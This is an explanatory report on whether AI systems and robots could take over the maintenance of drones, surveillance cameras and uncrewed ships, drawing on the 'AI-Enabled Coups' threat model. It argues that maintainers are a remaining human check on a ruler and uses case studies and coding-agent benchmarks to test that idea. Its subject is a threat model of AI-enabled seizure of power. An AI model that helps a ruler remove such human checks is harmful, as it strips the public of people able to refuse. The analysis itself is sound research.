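# AI that maintains, retrains and repairs automated systems without human engineers

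## Why automated force still depends on the people who maintain it

A coercive system is the machines, software and organisation with which a state or group watches, detains or uses force on people. Such systems include armed drones, camera networks, the recognition software behind the cameras and the computers that run it. Maintenance means fixing a system's software, retraining its models, and servicing and repairing its hardware so that it keeps performing acceptably. People still do most of this work, but AI systems that write and test code, and robots that can handle tools, could take over a growing share of it, and perhaps eventually all of it.

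AI that can maintain automated systems without human engineers matters for politics because no ruler governs alone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even a dictator depends on many people who might refuse, because armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. It cites political scientist Milan Svolik's 2012 book on authoritarian rule to support the claim that autocrats must win over key groups such as the military. It also gives examples of refusal. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, senior US justice officials left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him, and soldiers have often declined to help with coups.

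They argue that advanced AI would remove this constraint. Drones and robots that obey one person could replace soldiers, and AI systems could do the work of officials. A general strike would lose its force once machines could do the strikers' jobs. After a successful coup, the new ruler could even do without the supporters who had helped.

Most of this argument concerns people who carry out orders. Davidson and colleagues account for the people who maintain the equipment by assuming AI that surpasses top human experts and can also control robots able to replace manual labourers. They acknowledge that such systems lay far beyond those of April 2025. If the two abilities arrive together, mechanics can be replaced at the same time as soldiers, but the abilities may well arrive separately. A drone that can find and shoot a person without a pilot still comes back with a worn bearing, and those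 skills do not help with changing it. A ruler who has automated only the fighting still needs people to maintain the machines.

Dependence on maintenance workers matters more the longer an automated force has to last. Small forces have sometimes been enough to take power. Davidson and colleagues mention 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. A coup on that scale could be over before any machine needed servicing. But they also warn that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup might stay in power indefinitely, and over years their machines would wear out and need repair or replacement.

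The history of earlier machines gives a more general reason to expect new human work around automated weapons. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* distinguishes substitution, where a machine takes over a job, from complementarity, where the machine makes other jobs more necessary. The car replaced the horse-drawn carriage but created a need for roads, petrol stations and repair shops. Computers created work designing interfaces and fixing glitches. The pattern may not continue, because earlier machines could not do the complementary work themselves and future AI systems might. It is still a reason to check who maintains an automated weapon before concluding that it no longer depends on people.

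### Operating, maintaining and building

Operating a system means using it for its purpose, such as flying a drone, watching video or choosing whom to stop. Building means making new machines and parts or developing new software. Maintenance lies between the two, and shortages of operators are easy to confuse with shortages of maintainers. *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes trouble staffing the specialist posts that monitor surveillance equipment along the Canadian border. Those specialists are operators, and without them even working cameras can go unwatched. Software that recognised people in the video would relieve that shortage, but it would not repair the cameras.

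Whether someone is doing maintenance depends on the task, not their job title. A border agent who restarts a frozen computer is briefly doing maintenance. Fitting a spare motor is maintenance, but making the motor is building, so maintainers depend on other people to make their parts. A new radar on an old tower may both restore lost performance and add new capability, and only the restoration counts as maintenance. An army that treats its drones as disposable still depends on people, because factory workers must build the replacements.

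Maintenance itself divides into work on software, on models and on hardware.

Software maintenance means correcting faults in code, closing security holes and keeping programs compatible with other programs and devices. The computer scientist David Parnas described this work in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on the computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned missile shield. As Lindsay recounts, Parnas pointed out that the armed forces flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He thought that military software became reliable only through such fixes in the field. He expected the shield to fail partly because a missile defence battle would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for them.

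Model maintenance covers the trained parts of a system, such as the component that decides whether a shape in a video is a person. Its main task is retraining, which means updating a model on new data to restore or improve its accuracy. A model can become inaccurate because the world has changed, even if its code and hardware still work. Parnas saw a version of this problem in hand-written software. Fire-control programs rely on assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and the enemy can change some of those weapons on the day of battle.

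Hardware maintenance covers cleaning, adjusting, replacing and repairing physical parts. Its workload grows more with the size of the fleet than that of the other two kinds of maintenance. A software team can send the same correction to ten machines or ten thousand that share a fault, so the team need not grow much with the fleet. Motors and lenses wear out one at a time, and a person or robot has to service each one on site. Twice as many machines in similar use will therefore need roughly twice as many repairs.

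### The staff behind an uncrewed aircraft

The word "uncrewed" can be misleading for the MQ-9 Reaper, the US Air Force's large armed drone. Airman Magazine's *Airframe*, an official Air Force fact sheet, lists a crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator, both remote. That counts only the people at the controls at one moment. Keeping a patrol over one area for 24 hours takes several aircraft and successive shifts. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) listed 14 pilots, 14 sensor operators and 77 maintenance staff, or nearly three maintainers for every person flying the aircraft or working its sensors.

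Personnel totals for a whole drone operation also include analysts and commanders. *Apples and Oranges*, an old, undated article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, put the total for one patrol at about 170 people for the Reaper and its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that the larger Global Hawk took about 260, of whom about 160 analysed images. Image analysis is operating work, and recognition software might greatly reduce it, but the maintenance posts would remain.

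The Air Force has since used different methods to reduce its need for local pilots and for maintainers abroad. Creech Air Force Base's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* describes the older arrangement, in which a launch-and-recovery crew near the runway got the aircraft into the air over a direct radio link, then handed it by satellite to a distant mission crew. A separate squadron maintained the ground terminals. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2024 that the Reaper could now take off and land automatically, and that its operations used to require launch-and-recovery aircrews at each location. So automation reduced the need for local pilots. In the same article, the Air Force also hoped to "minimize the number of maintainers" it sent abroad by training people to understand and do more of one another's jobs, so that a smaller team could cover the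 necessary work.

AVweb's *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander* reports that Lieutenant General James Slife, then head of Air Force special operations, complained about the Reaper's ground crews and the mobile air conditioning that its electronics needed on the ground. Another Air Force general, David Tabor, told a hearing that about 135 Reapers remained and still filled 56 "combat lines" worldwide, according to Breaking Defense. If each line needed the 77 maintenance posts of the 2015 breakdown, the total would be about 4,300, or 32 for every aircraft. This estimate is rough because it applies an old staffing pattern to a newer fleet.

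### A camera network that went without repair

In October 2024, NBC News reported on an internal US Border Patrol memo about the camera towers along the Mexican border. Roughly 150 of 500 cameras were out of service, with "significant impacts" on operations, as The Independent also reported. Officials replied that other layers of security remained, according to Fox News.

Three Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives then wrote to the Department of Homeland Security with a worse figure. Green, Higgins and Bishop (2024) wrote that sources had told them more than 66 percent of the cameras in one upgrade programme did not work, and multiple towers had been out for more than a year. This figure and the memo's figure of about a third can both be true, because the higher one covers a single programme. The memo's figure is safer to use, because the chairmen did not name their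 sources and were attacking the administration a few weeks before an election.

According to the letter, the Federal Aviation Administration was responsible for the repairs. The agency, better known for regulating air traffic, worked for the border agency under an agreement and hired contractors. Reason quotes a February 2024 GAO assessment in which border officials expected the tower programme's budget for operations and support to fall 23 percent short in fiscal year 2024 and 36 percent short in 2025. GAO warned that this could leave existing towers nonoperational. The failures eight months later are consistent with that warning, although it doesn't establish how many of the 150 cameras failed for lack of money. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group critical of border surveillance, argued that the failures were not new and that the system had performed badly for decades.

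In GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), published in June, officials say the older towers have been available more of the time since February 2025. They credit spare parts, along with new radars, cameras and power equipment that give the towers autonomous functions. GAO gives no percentage, so the improvement can't be compared with the third that was missing in 2024. The programme has just over 800 towers in the field and plans to have about 2,300 by March 2034, all with autonomous capabilities. Officials told GAO that they had the funds for all deployments through fiscal year 2028 but needed more than planned to maintain the towers. They also expected to hire more people in logistics, engineering and project management.

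The autonomy here is mostly in surveillance. A tower that can spot a person without an agent watching the screen needs fewer operators, but it stops detecting anyone when its power supply fails, just as any other tower would.

### Measuring dependence

"Dependence on maintainers" can mean several things, and it helps to measure them separately.

The number of people a system needs is the fewest who can keep its performance above a stated level. One Reaper patrol in 2015 needed about 77 people, if the published staffing was close to the minimum.

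*How easily they can be replaced* depends on how long it takes and how much it costs to find and train substitutes. Rules about who may do the work can lengthen this time as much as the skill the work requires. The border agency's handbook, which Green and colleagues quote, reserves access to systems with sensitive information for US citizens, with some exceptions. The chairmen complained that repair contractors were employing people who were not US citizens. Enforcing the rule more strictly would leave fewer people to repair the broken cameras.

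The absence of maintainers is felt when the system's performance drops below the acceptable level. If all human work stops at once, the time until this happens is the system's unattended endurance.

These measures can point in different directions. One engineer may be the only person who understands an old control program, in which case the number is one, replacement is very hard, and the absence might go unnoticed for two years. Lens cleaners may be numerous and easy to replace, and missed within weeks. It is the comparison of the last two measures that tells a ruler most. If new mechanics take three weeks to train and the fleet stays useful for six weeks without any, a walkout is a nuisance. If training takes a year, the fleet is gone long before the replacements are ready. (Whether mechanics in that position could actually restrain a ruler also depends on whether they can act together.)

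For machines that fail and return to service, engineers express the effect of repair as availability, the share of time a machine is fit for use:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

An imaginary fleet of 200 drones flies around the clock except during repairs, and each drone fails on average once in 100 flight hours. If a repair takes 5 hours, availability is 100 ÷ 105, or 95 percent, and about 190 drones are in the air. If the same drones take 50 hours to repair, availability is 100 ÷ 150, or 67 percent, and about 133 are in the air. Repair time has to include waiting for a part or a mechanic, so a ten-minute motor swap counts as a three-day repair if the motor takes three days to arrive.

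With the same numbers, a walkout by half the mechanics would ground about 90 more drones. When 190 drones are flying and repairs take 5 hours, nearly two drones fail every hour and between nine and ten are under repair at any time. If each repair occupies one mechanic, ten mechanics must be on duty day and night. If five of them leave, the other five can finish only one repair an hour between them, so broken drones pile up until only 100 are flying, few enough to produce one failure an hour. Most of the grounded drones would be waiting for a mechanic.

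Without repair, the working fleet shrinks. If the failure rate is constant, so that a heavily used drone is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one, the average number still working after *t* flight hours is 200 × e^(−*t*/100).

| Flight hours without repair | Drones still working, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 24 | 157 |
| 69 | 100 |
| 100 | 74 |
| 230 | 20 |
| 530 | 1 |

A ruler who flew this fleet continuously would lose about a fifth of it in one day and nine-tenths in ten days. Buying more drones helps little if they all fly, because a fleet of 400 falls to 200 after 69 hours and then shrinks as the table shows. Buying more reliable drones helps more, since doubling the time between failures doubles every figure in the left-hand column. Flying fewer drones at once also helps. If 20 drones in the air are enough and the other 180 wait in storage, one fails every five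 hours and the reserve lasts 900 hours, about four times as long as when all 200 fly until only 20 are left.

The real curve would probably be worse in the later hours, because bearings and batteries age and the surviving drones would fail more often. Batteries age even in storage. The formula also assumes that drones fail independently, but a software fault or an outdated recognition model is present in every drone and could ground the whole fleet in an afternoon.

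### The weakest-link rule

A working force needs many kinds of maintenance together, and they don't all become urgent at the same time. Imagine a drone force with the following needs. Without replacement motors and batteries, too few drones fly after 10 days. Without retraining, the recognition model makes too many mistakes after 60 days. The digital certificates by which drones and control computers recognise each other expire after 90 days, and failed servers cripple the control centre after a year. If every one of these tasks is necessary, the force has an unattended endurance of 10 days. The general rule is that endurance equals the shortest of the separate times:

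unattended endurance = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

where each *t* is how long the system performs acceptably with one of the necessary tasks left undone.

If AI systems learned to retrain the recognition model, renew the certificates and keep the servers running, the force's endurance would still be 10 days. If robots instead learned to change motors and batteries while people still did all the other work, endurance would rise to 60 days, at which point the recognition model would become the limit.

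The same reasoning applies to the percentages people usually use to describe automation. Suppose a force employs 1,000 maintainers and machines take over the work of 990 of them, cutting the headcount by 99 percent. If the remaining ten change the motors, the force can still go only 10 days without people, as before. If the ten replace servers, it can go a year. The share of work automated is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of independence, which depends on what work is left and how long it can wait. The rule also doesn't imply that the ten are powerful, since a ruler may find ten people easier to pay, guard and replace than a thousand.

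Whether a maintenance task is necessary depends on how well the system has to perform. The Border Patrol lost nearly a third of its tower cameras and kept operating with the rest. Those repairs could wait if covering most of the border was good enough, but if every stretch needed a working camera, the system had failed as soon as any stretch was left without one. A ruler who accepts more gaps and mistakes can use the same machines for longer. The drone fleet, for example, lasts longer if the ruler needs only 20 aircraft instead of 100.

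Chance failures further shorten the time a force can run without human help. Suppose that a force depends on 100 automated tasks, and that each has a 99 percent chance of getting through a month without human help. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 get through is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so in most months at least one task would need human help.

Automating a task also doesn't make its *t* infinite. A robot that changes motors needs maintenance for its own motors, its software and the model that recognises the parts it handles. The robot may extend the drones' endurance from 10 days to many months, but the dependence on people ends only if other machines can repair the robot and keep it supplied with parts for as long as the force has to last.

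## Machines that run for long periods with nobody on site

Some machines, such as space probes and data centres on the seabed, already run for months or years where no mechanic can reach them. Designers might manage the same for cameras and armed drones, and a ruler could then go a long time without mechanics or repair robots. But people use "unattended" for several situations, and in most of them somebody is still at work.

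### Three meanings of "unattended"

*No one on site* means nobody is close enough to touch the machine. *No one working from a distance* means no engineer sends it commands, corrects its software or deals with its faults over a radio or network link. *No resupply* means it gets no outside fuel or spare parts, and no electricity from a grid that other people run.

Unattended endurance allows no human work, so it requires the first two conditions, and also the third when people provide the supplies. Space planners use "endurance" differently. *A Historical Review of Logistics Mass and Crew Time Demands* (Lynch, Owens and colleagues, 2024) defines it as crewed operating time between cargo deliveries. A spacecraft could have high endurance by that definition even if astronauts repaired it every day.

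A police drone that recharges itself in a box on a roof may run for weeks with nobody on site. But if a technician at headquarters updates its software and the city grid supplies its power, it still depends on people elsewhere.

The automation a machine needs depends on whether it must run without remote engineers, on-site technicians or suppliers. Remote engineers already do all their work through a computer, so a capable enough AI system could take over their job without a body. Replacing on-site technicians takes either a robot or a machine that doesn't break. Replacing suppliers means automating transport and factories too.

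| Case | Longest run with nobody on site | Human work from a distance | Resupply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1, a space probe | Since its launch in 1977 | Yes, including a memory repair in 2024 | None |
| Project Natick, a data centre on the seabed | Two years | Yes, at least to give it computing jobs | Electricity |
| US Navy engine tests | 30 days with nobody touching the engine | None allowed | Fuel |
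| *Defiant*, a crewless ship | At least five days | Remote start-up planned | Fuel, from a crewed vessel |
| International Space Station | None, crewed continuously | Yes, by ground staff | Regular cargo flights |

### How designers buy endurance

One way to keep a machine running unattended is to run its parts well below their limits. A motor that could deliver 100 kilowatts stays cooler and wears more slowly if it never delivers more than 50. Another is to use few moving parts, so that there is less to lubricate and align and less that can wear out. A sealed case keeps out dust and damp and stops people from touching the parts inside.

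Many spacecraft also have a safe mode. After a serious fault, the spacecraft switches off everything it can spare, protects its power supply and waits for instructions. This prevents one fault from causing others, but without remote operators to send those instructions, the spacecraft would not resume its work.

Spare units are the easiest method to put numbers on. Suppose a pump has a 20 percent chance of failing during a mission, and a ship carries three pumps, any one of which is enough. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

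0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

Two extra pumps cut the risk to one twenty-fifth of what it was. The gain is much smaller if the ship needs two working pumps at once, because the ship then fails if any two of the three break, and the chance of that is 10.4 percent.

The result also depends heavily on the pumps failing independently. Suppose each pump still has a 20 percent chance of failing, but 5 percentage points of that come from something that stops all three together, such as dirty fuel or a mistake in their control software. The chance of losing every pump is now about 5.4 percent, nearly seven times as high as before. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared causes, so adding more pumps would hardly help. The risk can't fall below 5 percent until the designer addresses those causes, perhaps by giving one pump a separate fuel tank and different control software.

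Even when failures have no shared cause, a machine with many different parts needs many spares, because a spare pump is no use when a fan breaks. If a ship needs 100 kinds of part and carries three of each, with the same odds as the pumps, the chance that no kind runs out is 0.992 to the power of 100, or about 45 percent. Raising that above 99 percent takes six of each, or 600 parts where 100 would be enough if nothing failed. Owens and de Weck describe this problem for a crewed flight to Mars, where no delivery could arrive in time, in *Systems Analysis of In-Space Manufacturing Applications for the International Space Station*. They write that the mass of spares grows exponentially as planners try to reduce the risk of losing the crew.

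The cheapest method, where possible, is to install a few extra units at the start and never repair the ones that fail. This works when the system can tolerate losing, for example, a tenth of its units.

### A probe that engineers repaired from Earth

Nobody has touched or resupplied Voyager 1 since NASA launched it. In November 2023 it began sending back only gibberish, Scientific American reports, though engineers could still send it signals and tell that it was operating.

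NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* describes the diagnosis. In early March 2024, the team sent a command that prompted the probe to return the memory contents of its flight data subsystem, the computer that packages its data for transmission. A small part of that memory was corrupt because a chip had failed. Nobody could replace the chip, so the engineers split up the code it had held and moved the pieces to spare parts of memory where they would fit. They also had to correct every reference to the code's old location.

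The team sent the first piece of code to Voyager 1 on 18 April. A radio signal took about 22½ hours each way, according to *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth*, an announcement from JPL, which manages the mission. On 20 April, the team could check the probe's health for the first time in five months. In the following weeks, the team still had to move the code that returns scientific data.

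Voyager 1 has run for nearly half a century with no one on site, but it could not have worked properly for that long without help from Earth. It began transmitting nonsense in November 2023 and would have gone on doing so if people had not worked out how to use its spare memory for a repair. Scientists could wait more than five months for their data, but a ruler facing an uprising could not wait that long for a camera network to be repaired.

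This repair involved only diagnosis and software work, whereas a broken antenna would have needed physical repair. An AI system might therefore learn to do this kind of job.

### A sealed data centre

Microsoft's Project Natick tested whether a data centre could do without technicians. In 2018 a team sank a cylinder holding 12 racks of servers off Orkney, in Scotland. Sea water cooled the servers, and the team had filled the cylinder with nitrogen, which is less corrosive to computer equipment than oxygen, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*. The cylinder stayed on the seabed until Microsoft retrieved it on 9 July 2020, and nobody could replace a failed disk during those two years.

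Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports that its undersea servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. AIwire (2020) reports that the control group used the same components. About 1 percent of the undersea servers failed in two years. ITPro gives the count as eight failures among 864 servers, and TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* gives it as eight among 855.

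That result suggests that a machine doesn't always do worse without its maintainers. The project's leader, Ben Cutler, thought the absence of people helped explain the result, TechRadar reports. A technician who opens a cabinet to replace one part can knock another loose. But the servers on the seabed also sat in nitrogen and in stable conditions, and a single comparison can't separate these effects.

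Natick also shows how much a designer can achieve by tolerating failures. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft* quotes an update in which Cutler said he had an economic model based on losing a certain number of servers over time. The approach suits servers because they are interchangeable. A data centre that loses 1 percent of them loses about 1 percent of its capacity, and software can move the work elsewhere. A system with overlapping cameras might tolerate failures nearly as well, but a ship with one rudder can't tolerate losing it.

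The cylinder still depended on people, however. It drew electricity from outside and ran computing jobs that people gave it, including research on COVID-19. Microsoft has since shelved the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*, so although the method worked well for two years, there is no record of how it performs after five or ten.

### Engines and a ship with no crew

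Ships are closer to a coercive system because they run heavy machinery and are exposed to salt water and weather. Before the US Navy could start developing large uncrewed ships, Congress required it to show that their engines could run for 720 hours, or 30 days, without attention. NAVSEA, the command that develops and buys the Navy's ships, announced the first success, a "no touch" run of a diesel generator, in *U.S. Navy Successfully Completes Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Milestone* (2023).

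Five more teams followed, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024). The rules allowed no human intervention and no preventive or corrective maintenance on the equipment. These tests come closest to measuring unattended endurance as defined here, but they covered only an engine system and lasted only a month.

The last test took place in Utah between 19 June and 5 September. The run itself took 30 days, and NAVSEA does not explain the other 48, which could have been spent on preparation or on attempts that ended early. It would be useful to know which, because passing once is fairly weak evidence of long endurance. If failures come at a constant rate, an engine with only a 10 percent chance of lasting a year would still have an 83 percent chance of lasting 30 days.

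Blue Water has tested its propulsion system in the ocean for more than 1,000 hours, according to Marine Link's *Blue Water Surpasses 1000 Hours of Ocean-Based Testing* (2026). The ocean is a harsher environment than a test stand, but a cumulative total is easier to reach than a continuous run of the same length with nobody touching the engine.

The *Defiant* is the most ambitious attempt to apply these ideas to a whole ship. The company Serco built the 180-foot vessel for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, under the No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme. It has nowhere for people to sleep or cook. DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) calls the design principle "graceful degradation", meaning that individual pieces of equipment may fail, but enough should keep working for the ship to meet its requirements at 15 knots or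 more after a year at sea. The design spreads power generation around the ship and adds large batteries.

A Serco engineer told Naval News that the NOMARS programme's features included 90 percent reliability at sea for a year (*Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*). If that means a 90 percent chance of getting through the year, and failures come at a constant rate, a ship with nobody aboard to maintain it would suffer a disabling failure only about once every nine and a half years on average.

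The trials so far have been much shorter. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a log of the ship's progress, records that the *Defiant* left Washington state in early September 2025 and covered more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days to reach Port Hueneme in California. It then sailed another 1,000 nautical miles and returned to Long Beach at the end of the month, so the second trip can't have lasted much more than two weeks. Engineers spent part of the winter modifying the ship to make it more reliable. It was back on the water in February 2026 and, according to the 27 March entry, was in acceptance trials for new navigation and machinery-control software.

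In 2022 DARPA had planned a three-month demonstration at sea, but the log up to March records no voyage of that length. Two weeks without a failure are weak evidence that a ship could last a year. If the risk of failure is constant, as assumed before, a ship with only a 10 percent chance of lasting the year would get through two weeks about nine times in ten.

People are still changing the ship's main systems. *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform* (Marine Technology News, May 2026) reported plans to try four low-maintenance generators on it. In November, Arc Boats announced that it would supply an electrical system that can recover from faults by itself. The announcement, published in Seapower as *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), gives the ship's time at sea as up to 90 days, while DARPA gives it as up to a year. These are suppliers' descriptions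 of equipment not yet proven on a long voyage.

Some work has moved off site without disappearing. According to the Arc Boats announcement, starting a high-voltage system used to take a technician on the spot, but the new design lets someone do it remotely. Refuelling has changed in a similar way. In a DARPA trial with two vessels, both had people aboard, but those on the receiving vessel did none of the work. Later, a third vessel, the *Defiant*, took on water in place of fuel with nobody aboard. The supplying vessel still had a crew in both cases.

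### The space station as a contrast

The International Space Station meets none of the three conditions. Its crew does the hands-on work, people on the ground direct them, and cargo ships bring the parts. Its operations and research cost about $4.1 billion a year, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024). The auditors expected more repairs as the station aged, and warned that some replacement parts would become harder to get as suppliers stopped making them and that NASA relied on a single launch provider.

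Stromgren, Escobar and colleagues analysed astronauts' timesheets from July 2011 onwards in *Predicting Crew Time Allocations for Lunar Orbital Missions*. The crew together spent 12.8 hours a week on routine operations, such as housekeeping, managing supplies and updating software, and another 11.6 hours finding, moving and counting stored items. A spacewalk used nearly 40 hours of crew time, with only nine spent on the walk itself and the rest on preparation and cleaning up.

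Stromgren and colleagues give no weekly total for repairs and preventive maintenance, because the time needed depends on the spacecraft's equipment, but they call this work a major factor in how much time the crew has left. Earlier, just over a year after the station reached its full crew of six, officials told SpaceNews that 20 to 25 percent of the time set aside for experiments went to maintaining the racks that held them.

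The space station's maintenance hours overstate how much work a ruler would have to automate, because much of the station's equipment exists to keep the maintainers alive. Stromgren and colleagues listed 13 critical systems for a lunar station that NASA was then planning. Five of them, including the one that removes carbon dioxide, would run only during the 30 days a year when people were aboard. The other eight would have to keep running through the remaining 335 days without a crew. The *Defiant* has no cabins, so it also avoids maintenance on equipment that supports a crew.

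### Whether the same methods would work for a coercive system

These machines operated in easier conditions than most weapons or cameras do. Voyager 1 crosses nearly empty space, Natick's servers sat in still nitrogen, and the Navy's engines ran on land. Their tasks hardly changed from month to month. A surveillance drone has to land, often roughly, and people may throw stones at it or shoot it down. Recognition models can also go out of date, and sealing the case does not prevent that.

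The successful cases also reflect a selection effect. Engineers try to do without technicians where the task suits it or where sending a technician is impossible, and they don't build sealed, crewless versions of machines that jam every week. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how long an average machine would last unattended.

An opponent also makes redundancy less reliable. Spare units help against storms and worn bearings because these cause failures more or less at random. But someone who wants to disable a police force's drones will look for a method that works on all of them, such as a jammer or a flaw in their shared software. In the pump example, the attacker is trying to raise the 5 percent. Buying more drones of the same type would leave the force just as exposed, while buying several different types would require more kinds of spare parts and more software maintenance.

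A state can't afford to build ten thousand cameras to the standard of a space probe, but it doesn't need to. It can accept that some will fail, as Microsoft did with its servers and the Border Patrol in effect did with its cameras. A ruler with many cheap, interchangeable machines can tolerate failures better than NASA can, at least until the same fault affects all of them at once.

Remote engineers are a harder problem for such a ruler. Good design can remove the need for many technicians, but the few people who can still correct the software may then matter more. A small fault in one chip made Voyager 1, an otherwise working probe, useless until its team found a way around it. If a similar fault spread through a drone fleet, the people able to fix it would have a lot of leverage over the ruler, unless AI could do their work.

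A defender of automated force might answer that a ruler doesn't need machines that run for 46 years, because a coup can be over in days and a strike in weeks. If the machines run for three months, the ruler has that long to train new mechanics, arrest the strike's leaders or make a deal with them. That is more than enough time in the earlier example, where mechanics take three weeks to train. Machines held in reserve would give the ruler even longer.

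This reply is right about short crises. Thirty days unattended is already achievable for an engine, and 90 days is a plausible goal for a whole ship, though the public record of the *Defiant* is well short of that. The reply is much weaker for a ruler who wants to stay in power for years, because somebody has to be there each time the machines come back for repair. DARPA itself plans for the ships to have quick repairs in port between long voyages.

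DARPA's plan for repairing the *Defiant* may help a ruler more than the ship's months at sea. The ship has replaceable modules, and DARPA expects people to be able to repair it with the equipment found in an ordinary yacht yard. A navy that can repair its ships at almost any small yard has far less to fear from a walkout at one of its own bases.

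## AI agents that change software over months without breaking it

Coding agents are the most likely candidates to take over remote software work like the Voyager 1 repair. These are AI systems that read, change and test software over many steps without a person directing each step. They can already fix many faults that someone describes to them. A ruler who wanted to dismiss the programmers would also need agents that can keep the same software working through hundreds of changes, any of which can break something that used to work.

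### Why software that nobody touches stops working

Software engineers usually divide maintenance into four kinds. Corrective maintenance fixes faults, such as a crash whenever a drone's battery reading arrives late. Adaptive maintenance keeps a program working when its surroundings change, such as when a new camera sends video in a different format. Preventive maintenance removes weaknesses before they cause trouble, often by simplifying code so that the next change is safer. Perfective maintenance makes a working program faster or more useful. Much perfective work is closer to building, because it adds an ability instead of preserving one. A ruler could put that work off for years, but adaptive work is harder to delay.

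Code needs maintenance even though it doesn't wear out, because the things it depends on change. Most programs use libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain, and a new version of a library may drop a function that the program calls. Keeping the old version avoids that problem but leaves its security holes open. A program may also need changes when a manufacturer stops making the processor it runs on, because the replacement may not run the old code.

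The computer scientist Meir Lehman's laws of software evolution state that a program in real-world use must keep changing or become steadily less useful, and that its structure grows more complex with each change unless somebody works to simplify it. So the changes that keep a program useful also make it harder to change. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic estimate that maintenance makes up 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost.

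### Solving one task and maintaining a codebase

Most tests of coding agents set one task at a time. The agent receives a codebase (all the source code of a program) that people wrote, makes a change, and passes if the program then behaves correctly. The examiners discard the change and start the next task from fresh code. Some tasks are very long. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* gives agents up to 20 hours for jobs such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language. But nobody has to build on the result, so a clumsy solution that works gets the same credit as one that would be easy to extend.

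Maintenance also requires avoiding regressions, which are changes that break something that worked before. Several benchmarks published in 2026 test for regressions by having an agent keep working on the code it has already changed.

SWE-CI contains 100 stretches of real history from 68 Python projects. Each stretch spans an average of 233 days and 71 commits (saved sets of changes). The agents receive the earlier version and try to make it pass the tests that the later version passes. In each of up to 20 rounds, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent edits the code to meet them. The 233 days are therefore the time that people took, and the agents did not work for months or retrace the 71 commits.

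Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Most of the models avoided all regressions in fewer than a quarter of the histories, and only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, did so in more than half. The measure is strict because a regression still counts if the agent repairs it in the next round. The programmer agent also could not run any tests, a handicap that a real agent wouldn't have. For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds, perhaps because the easy requirements were done by then.

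*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used bigger steps. It grouped the commits of seven well-known open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of work that changed about 27 files on average. In the continuous runs, agents built each milestone on their own earlier code, while in the comparison runs they started each one from the project developers' code.

The score for a milestone combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision is, roughly, the number of tests it fixes divided by the number it fixes or breaks. The score is their harmonic mean:

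score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that does everything requested but breaks three old tests for every new one it makes pass has a recall of 100 percent, a precision of 25 percent and a score of 40 percent.

In *EvoClaw*, AI agents scored above 80 percent on isolated milestones but at most 38 percent in continuous work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93 to 21 percent on scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. These scores include partial credit, although the paper's lay summary in the conference record describes them as shares of tasks solved. On the stricter measure, which counts only fully completed milestones, the best agent reached 13 percent.

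The agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but they failed to keep the old ones working. An average milestone came with about 17 tests of new behaviour and more than 6,200 of existing behaviour, so one careless edit to a widely shared function could break many features that already worked. This happened quickly, with Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, taking under three hours per project in Anthropic's own agent software.

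### Messy code or unrepaired failures

The comparison runs in SWE-Milestone show that harder later tasks don't fully explain why agents' performance declines. Two other possible explanations are that agents write code that works but is hard to build on, and that they leave failures behind that interfere with the next task.

Chen and colleagues found some evidence that agents write awkward code. They compared the agents' code with human developers' code on the problems the agents solved, using a maintainability index that reflects, among other things, how many different paths a program can take. All 20 models did worse than the humans on this index, though 15 did better on surface conventions such as line length and naming. The agents also changed fewer lines, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the humans had used the extra lines to structure the code better.

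In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark called SWE-Maintain, which has 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent does each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The task, agent and tests stay the same, so the difference between the two results measures the effect of building on the agent's code instead of the developers'.

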